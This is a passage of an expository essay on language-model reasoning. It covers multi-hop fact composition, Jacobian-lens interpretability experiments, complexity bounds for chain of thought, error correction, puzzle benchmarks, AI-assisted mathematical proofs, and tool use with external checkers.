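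Smaller models struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, dated December 2025, Allen-Zhu reports 64 training runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people and then introduces three more, saying for each which of the first three shares their birth year. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within five points of that, although they were at least 99% accurate at repeating a year that the prompt stated directly. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most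 of their advantage.

These were base models trained on one trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, which could sometimes combine facts from the prompt, is the same size but was trained on far more text and also trained to follow instructions. Greenblatt gave a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, complete tables of the facts it needed and repeated the problem several times. It answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of those with four hops. So the ability to combine facts from the prompt appears late in training and becomes quite reliable in large models, but models are still worse at combining facts from memory.

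Scale therefore helps, but the evidence doesn't show which kind of scale is responsible. Larger models have more layers left for a second look-up after the first, and more training text trains models to use more facts as the last step. Greenblatt's comparison can't separate these effects because the commercial models differ in both respects and in many others.

### Reading silent steps with the Jacobian lens

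For larger models, the best evidence on what the bridge looks like comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which adds to the logit lens a matrix J for each layer ℓ that translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t
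lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The derivative measures how much the final vector at position t′ changes when the earlier vector changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts, the current position and all later positions. It therefore picks out words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

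In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens shows intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 follows a little later, and the answer, 49, does so only in the last layers.

The lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. They define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a small number of these directions with non-negative weights. The J-space part of the model's vectors accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. It carries meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

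### Replacing the bridge

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant":

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors, c gives the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new vector contains 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

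On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new bridge in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "ant" might already contain some "6", because the two swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

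Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the vector. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply the same bridge, such as China, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space part at its original value. Most of what the model represents about a bridge therefore plays little part in the next step.

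### One format for many circuits

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space. The model then answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This suggests that the questions relied on a shared copy of "France", because changing one of several separate copies would have left the other answers unchanged. In some parts of the network, J-space vectors have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary vectors do.

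The swap worked less consistently in a wider test, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling its strength raised the number of successes to 101. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, which matters for questions like the one about Tesla, where the bridge is a number. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a format that the lens vectors for number words do not match.

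The conversion account originally described how content enters and leaves a shared representation. The J-space results suggest that the same representation also connects one internal step to the next. An early circuit writes "spider" in a format that circuits for legs, webs or diet can all read, so the model doesn't need a separate connection for every pair of facts. If Balesni and colleagues' suspicion is right, a model that succeeds would need such a shared format. The lens finds vectors that make a model likely to output a word, and the swaps show that later layers can use those vectors as inputs. At least for some concepts, large models have apparently closed the gap between output and input forms that remained in Zhang and colleagues' small transformer.

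The format of an intermediate step can be independent of the task's language. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping "big" for "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". Because the swap is an intervention, it is better evidence of an English intermediate step than the logit-lens readings that Bayazit and colleagues questioned.

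### What a model can do without the J-space

To see which tasks depend on this format, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, to disturb its reasoning rather than its vocabulary. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

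The model could still write fluent text, judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find a passage that answers a question. But its summaries, translations, poems and decoded ciphers became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not interfered with. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

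A model can use the same knowledge through the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A model that continues a text with lines of even length must also keep track of how many characters it has written, but no number appears in the J-space meanwhile. The number appears when someone asks for the length of a line, and changing it changes the answer.

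A model may use a piece of information well in a routine task but be unable to combine it with anything else. Tests of only fluent writing or simple recall would not reveal that this ability was gone.

### Limits of the lens and of the comparison with the brain

The lens has vectors only for concepts that fit into a single token, so it leaves out many names and phrases, although Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions. They consider it an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever format the model uses. It shows almost nothing in the first third of the network, and they cannot rule out that the lens fails there. Even in the best case, nearly a third of the two-hop swaps did not produce the expected answer.

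In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the matrix mathematically and concluded that it mostly reflects a few words the model may produce soon. They proposed a modified lens that finds the correct intermediate concepts more often. Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Brauer and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens to their sums in DeepSeek V3 and found the numbers in the same places, but no more accurately than with the logit lens. The logit lens is simpler and may be good enough for tasks like theirs.

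Gurnee and colleagues took the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a system that all of them can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's present form, discuss the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the finding a landmark but have several reservations.

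In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache saw no proof in the first version of the paper that the same happens in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers represented both countries in proportion to the mixture, while layers from about a third of the way up settled on one or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four things in mind. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, and that the model holds around six ideas in all. The model still differs from the brain in other ways, since its J-space has no neurons of its own and it has no body or lasting memory of past conversations.

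Activity in the brain's workspace can circulate, while a forward pass only moves from lower layers to higher ones. This is the difference that matters most for two-hop questions. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers can partly make up for the lack of circulation, as they do in the arithmetic example. A model can also feed a result back to its lowest layers, but only by writing it down as a token.

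## Reasoning in written steps

A model can perform far more sequential steps in a chain of thought than in a single forward pass, because each token it writes goes back through all the layers. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, shows which problems these extra steps make solvable in principle. In practice, a model's success depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many it corrects.

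### What one forward pass can compute

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers with circuits, networks of gates that each turn one or more bits into a single bit. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from its input to its output. Depth counts sequential steps, because gates that lie side by side can work at the same time. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

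AC⁰: circuits of fixed depth with NOT, AND and OR gates can solve them
TC⁰: the same, with added majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1
P: an ordinary computer can solve them in polynomial time

Circuits in AC⁰ and TC⁰ have a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. AC⁰ lies within TC⁰, which lies within P. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but most researchers believe it is much smaller.

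A single forward pass falls within TC⁰. Each layer takes weighted averages over positions and then applies a fixed formula at each position. A circuit of small, fixed depth can do both, though it needs majority gates to average n numbers. Stacking one such circuit for each layer still gives a fixed depth, because the number of layers doesn't change with the input. The argument assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits, roughly what it takes to record a position in the input. With a constant number of bits, the model would stay within AC⁰.

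If TC⁰ really is smaller, some easy-looking problems have no single-pass solution that works for inputs of every length, whatever the model's weights. A single pass can find the final position of a marker that moves left and right along a line, because this only requires counting the moves. It is harder to find the final order of five cups in a row after someone repeatedly swaps two of them. An observer can easily follow one swap at a time, but nobody knows a fixed-depth shortcut, and complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

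### What written steps add

Someone who writes down the order of the cups after each swap needs only the last line and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this idea into a theorem. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before it answers, and TIME(t) for those that a simple computer can solve in about t steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

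TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. The transformer computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

For the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token per step, which records the symbol written, the machine's new state and the direction in which the head moved. It never stores the tape itself. To find the symbol now under the head, it

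1. adds up all the recorded movements to get the head's position,
2. finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position, and
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is back at position 1, and the symbol there is the one the machine wrote on its first visit.

The second step is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. At step i the transformer obtains the position x only as x/i, so the same position has a different value at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the four numbers x/i, 1/i, −x/i and −1/i. Since all four contain the factor 1/i, rescaling removes it, and two steps give the same vector exactly when the head was in the same position.

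The number of written tokens therefore works like a budget:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any problem that requires updating one of finitely many states, such as the order of the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof requires an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised layer normalisation. These assumptions probably don't matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report a later proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write. More importantly, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a polynomial number of passes through a large model can take far too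 much computation to be practical.

### Whether errors compound

A common objection is that long chains of thought must fail because every step adds a chance of error. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of getting all 1,023 moves right.

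Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the chance that steps r₁ to rₙ are all correct for a problem x as

p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

This is true of any sequence. The objection also assumes that every factor is about equally far below 1 and that one wrong step ruins the answer. The first assumption did not hold in experiments with small open-weight models. When a problem required 50 successive actions, 78.6% of the errors came from a single type of mistake, recalling the wrong name. Switching off a suitable attention head at the steps where Qwen2.5-7B went wrong raised its average accuracy on seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%, but this required knowing where the errors were. When an automatic detector located them instead, the gain was 6.8 points.

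The second assumption matters more. Suppose that a model errs with probability e at each step, repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, and spoils a share f of its correct steps by "correcting" them. The chance of a perfect result after n steps is then

[1 − e(1 − r) − (1 − e)f]ⁿ

For the ten-disk puzzle with e = 0.001, this gives:

| Errors repaired | Correct moves spoiled | Chance of a perfect result |
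|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% |
| 50% | None | 60% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 99% | None | 99% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 32% |

Repairing errors can make long chains workable even if the individual steps get no better. But the last row shows that checking does more harm than good if it changes even one correct move in a thousand to a wrong one. Models do make this kind of mistake, as the small Qwen3 model did in Han and Liu's test.

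Some errors delay a solution without preventing it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can reach the goal from any legal position, so a pointless legal move only makes the solution longer. Similarly, a mathematician who abandons a failed approach has lost time but can still solve the problem.

### How models respond to a wrong step

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured how often models recover from errors in their reasoning. They gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school maths problems and had the models finish each solution. They corrupted the steps in some of these solutions in one of five ways, using 100 problems for each type of corruption. They defined robustness as accuracy with corrupted steps divided by accuracy with intact ones. The last column gives the fitted increase in robustness for a model with ten times as many parameters.

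| Corruption | Accuracy, intact steps | Accuracy, corrupted steps | Increase in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 0.031 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.006 |

Wrong calculations in the given steps lowered accuracy the most, almost entirely in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT 5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop at all. In one problem, a boy had 42 + 14 buttons and gave half of them away. The given steps put the sum at 54, and GPT 4o-mini halved that to answer 27 instead of 28. In another, the steps included 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

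A false claim could also cause errors indirectly. In a problem about a man who adds five squats to his workout every day, Aravindan and Kejriwal followed correct steps with the claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem rather than adopting the equation. It let the daily increase itself grow by five and answered 60 instead of 45.

The scaling results warrant some caution. The companies behind the Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't publish their sizes, so Aravindan and Kejriwal estimated them, putting most of these models between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters. They argue that the logarithmic scale makes the exact numbers unimportant, but an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would still shift a model by about a third of the range. The increase is small for missing steps and irrelevant additions partly because most small models already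 had little room to improve. The results for units partly reflect the grading, since many questions don't specify the answer's unit.

Still, the difference between small and large models in the first row is too large for these problems to explain. It suggests that the share of errors repaired, r, rises with scale, at least when the error is as obvious as 40 − 7 = 89. The experiment doesn't show how well models find their own mistakes, which are likely to be less obvious.

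### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known evidence that written reasoning breaks down comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder without changing the rules, and whose solutions a program could check move by move. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change places; River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat; and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks. The paper compared models that think in writing with closely related versions that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

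On the easiest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, both kinds failed completely. The thinking models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although most were well below the token limit. The drop was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini.

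Shojaee and colleagues also examined the solutions in Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early, then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the right one late, and on the hardest it often settled on an early wrong answer. Putting the full solution procedure in the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where they tried it. This isn't very surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, whose procedure is in many textbooks. The models had probably already learned it, but they couldn't carry it out without making a mistake.

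A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the pattern. With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve disks it failed before move 50, even though the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves as the one for ten. The same moves evidently became harder to get right as part of a larger puzzle. The number of moves also predicts failure poorly across different puzzles. Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, an explanation that fits the retrieval account.

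*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was published as a reply within weeks, and its human author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out long answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It interprets the results as a sign that models have some awareness of their output limits. That would explain why they wrote less on the largest puzzles, since a model may not attempt an answer it predicts will be too long.

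These objections apply to some results more than others. If a move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for thirteen disks exceeds 64,000 tokens, so no model could have written it out. But Claude began to fail at eight disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,500 tokens. In the river puzzle, a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, so failures with six or more pairs don't show a weakness in the model. But Claude also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution.

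Later experiments support both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., July 2025) reports that reasoning models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues then solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They told a small model the procedure and asked it for one move at a time. Software outside the model repeated each request, counted the answers as votes, and accepted a move only when it had a large enough lead.

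This last result shows that a model that is nearly always right about one move can complete a million of them if something catches the rare errors and the model doesn't have to keep the whole puzzle in one long text. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* summarises the software engineer Sean Goedecke's objection that such puzzles mainly test "computer-like algorithm-following" and not the reasoning that mathematics requires. Quanta Magazine likewise contrasts the collapse on simple puzzles with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

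### A disproof made largely of known parts

Open research problems test the retrieval account better than Olympiad problems do, because no training text contains the solution to an open problem. Olympiad problems resemble earlier ones, so familiarity could explain those medals.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has 8 others at distance √5, 12 at distance 5 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in more ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Choosing a suitable distance and shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about

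n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements that do.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. The exponent in their version is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but still refutes the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the argument depends on ideas that several number theorists had already published. The points of Erdős's grid can be read as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Other number systems have their own whole numbers, and a system's degree is the number of ordinary coordinates needed to describe each number in it.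 Erdős used more and more primes in one fixed system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used systems of higher and higher degree. These systems form grids in many dimensions, which the model then projected onto the plane. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s how to build a suitable sequence of such systems.

The new step was to let the degree grow, which nothing in the earlier approach suggested. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so the choice of system seems not to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

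The mathematicians disagree about how much credit the proof deserves. Arul Shankar regards it as evidence that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if someone had given them a reason to look for one. Thomas Bloom says a human would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and knowledge of a specialised theory. Few people had all four, and he attributes the model's success to patience combined with very broad knowledge.

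Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure such things. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

The exponential term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible series of hints of that length. For this proof, Gowers suggests "look for a counterexample", "generalise the best known construction" and, with Sawin's help, a hint about number systems of increasing degree. Sawin doubts that the last hint would be quite enough. Gowers still guesses that the full series is short, and shorter than the one for a related conjecture of Erdős, whose human proof brought surprising tools into the field. He was relieved that the model had found a disproof rather than a proof, but he expected AI soon to solve problems that are harder to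 explain away.

### The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. A simple example is the map (x, y) → (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches small regions, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

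On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Checking the counterexample is easy because it only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two points to the same place. Finding it was evidently much harder, since the conjecture, which Terence Tao calls "notorious" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), had long been open.

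A formula that nobody had written down can't have been in the training text. It is less clear how far known methods led to it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but it offers no explanation for the coefficients.

The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorts most AI results in mathematics into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is not a counterexample. The hypothesis is that, for a certain function, all the zeros that govern how prime numbers are distributed lie on one vertical line. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) reports that the proof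 consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that it also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

Without repair, errors would compound over a proof of 17 million lines. If each line had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰⁰, so no feasible number of fresh attempts would have produced the proof. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can find and repair its errors one by one.

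Nobody has read the proof through, so we don't know whether it combines known techniques or introduces new ones. Alpöge released no version for human readers. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says such a version would be 60,000 pages long. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight and that this one therefore doesn't qualify. Their objection concerns what mathematicians want from a proof, and it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true or what the model was able to do. The model also didn't work alone. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which implies that he contributed more at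 the start.

### Whether recombination is still retrieval

Whether a result counts as retrieved depends on how close it has to be to the training text. The unit distance disproof alone shows that models can do more than reproduce solutions they have seen with small changes, because nobody had solved that problem. The newer model that produced it applied a method from one branch of mathematics to another, whereas GPT-4 couldn't adapt a cipher method from a shift of 3 to a shift of 2.

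A weaker version, in which models retrieve methods and recombine them, fits the same disproof well, though retrieval explains only where the parts came from. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows that it used published work by the number theorists Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. According to Shankar, who read the chain of thought, the model went quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. To do that, it had to recognise which of the retrieved ideas was promising and work out consequences that no text contained. If recombination counts as retrieval, so does most of the work of human mathematicians, who also build on published methods.

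The weaker version also makes few predictions, because every proof, even one with 17 million lines, recombines known rules of inference at a low enough level. The account would be testable only if it specified in advance which problems models can't solve, perhaps those whose proofs need a long series of hints in Gowers's sense. The Riemann hypothesis looks like such a problem, since human mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years. A readable version of the proof could show whether the problem needed a long series of hints or whether short hints would have been enough here too.

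These results don't show how often models succeed. Wood points out that the unit distance disproof doesn't reflect all the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong, and Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, notes that the best autonomous results came from running models through whole lists of problems. Such results are evidence that models can succeed at least once in many attempts (a high pass@k), but not that they usually succeed on a single attempt (a high pass@1).

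## Tools, checkers and interfaces

Lean helps a model write proofs by rejecting every step that doesn't follow. A calendar function helps on a smaller scale by doing the calculation. In both cases the model still has to put the problem into a form the program accepts, and other software has to pass it to the program. Errors can enter at either point.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks which weekday 14 March 2025 was, and the model has access to a calendar function. The harness first adds a description of the function to the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The call then proceeds as follows:

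1. The model writes a short text in an agreed format that names the function and gives the argument "2025-03-14".
2. A parser, a program that searches the model's output for such texts, turns it into a command.
3. The harness runs the function, which works out the weekday by fixed rules.
4. The harness adds the result, "Friday", to the text as new tokens.
5. The model continues from the longer text and writes its answer.

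The model itself only reads and writes text. If it has a Python interpreter instead of a ready-made function, it writes the procedure as well, but the steps are the same. Leaving out lucky guesses, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = P(call) × P(statement) × P(parse) × P(report)

The four factors are the probabilities that the model writes a call, that the call matches the user's question, that the parser recognises the call, and that the model reports the result correctly, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. A model that answers directly also has to get the calculation right, which Han and Liu's models often failed to do. The function gets it right practically every time.

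The conversion account therefore predicts that tools will remove errors of calculation but leave errors in stating the problem. If a user asks for the weekday of "03/04/2025", the model has to decide whether that means 4 March, a Tuesday, or 3 April, a Thursday. The function gives an exact answer for whichever date it receives. The error is less obvious with the date of the Gunpowder Plot, 5 November 1605. Python's standard date functions apply today's Gregorian calendar to every year and return Saturday, but England still used the Julian calendar, in which that date was a Tuesday. More exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the call specified a different day. Users have at least a chance of noticing such errors if they see the call as well as the answer.

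Giving a model a tool doesn't ensure that the model will use it well. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT models simple file and code tools, the models did slightly worse than without them.

### Models that propose and programs that check

A program can sometimes check an answer that no program could easily produce. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, a design for planning systems based on this idea. A language model generates a candidate plan and converts it into formats that checking programs, called critics, can read. The critics test whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the plan reaches the goal. Another program collects the problems they find and sends them to the model as its next prompt. This repeats until the plan passes every critic that tests correctness.

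A plan that leaves the loop has passed the tests, however the model arrived at it. The guarantee covers only the plans that come out, since the model may never propose a good one. It also depends on the critics' description of the domain, which lists the possible actions and what each requires and changes. If the description omits that trucks need fuel, the critics will accept a plan in which a truck runs out. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having models help write these descriptions and human experts correct them.

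They argued for the checker on the grounds that models plan badly alone. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of Blocks World problems without a worked example. It solved none of 600 when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They took this as evidence that models retrieve plans instead of making them.

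With feedback from a checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds, up from roughly a third without it, and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. In the version of Blocks World with misleading names, it solved only about 10%. If each round on the ordinary Blocks World problems had been an independent attempt with a one-in-three chance of success, 15 rounds would have solved nearly all of them, so the model must have kept failing at some problems despite the feedback.

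The claim about guarantees has held up best, and the large proofs of 2026 depend on the same arrangement. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves was fairly accurate for the models of 2024 but is too strong in general. A year later, reasoning models could solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles and very large river-crossing puzzles. They still failed on taller towers, so checking long plans still made sense.

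Kambhampati and colleagues originally argued, among other things, that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. This applies to a single token, but a model can write out intermediate steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows how much those steps add to what it can compute. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated that reply, but they regarded written steps as a change to the original task.

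They also argued that models can't check their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to map-colouring problems (strictly, the colouring of networks), it did worse than without criticism because it rejected correct solutions and ended up with wrong ones. Newer models do catch some errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, caught the mistake in 40 − 7 = 89, but catching such an obvious error is little evidence that a model can find a flaw in a long plan.

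### Fermat's Last Theorem, from prose to Lean

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Putting it into the proof checker Lean took more than conversion, because a proof written for people skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published results, whereas Lean needs every step and contained only a small part of mathematics. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, but Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days in August 2026.

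The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each entry contains one statement, a plain-language description and, eventually, a proof. Fermat's theorem was at the top of the tree from the first day. Agents used the tree to decide what to prove next and could search it for results to reuse.

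Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes commented on priorities, but contributed no other Lean code and no mathematics. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked each other's before trying to prove them. Lean rejects wrong proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so without these checks agents could end up searching for a proof that doesn't exist. The checks caught several false statements early. On the third day, for instance, one agent had planned a proof around the claim that the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong, and the first found a counterexample and gave up the plan.

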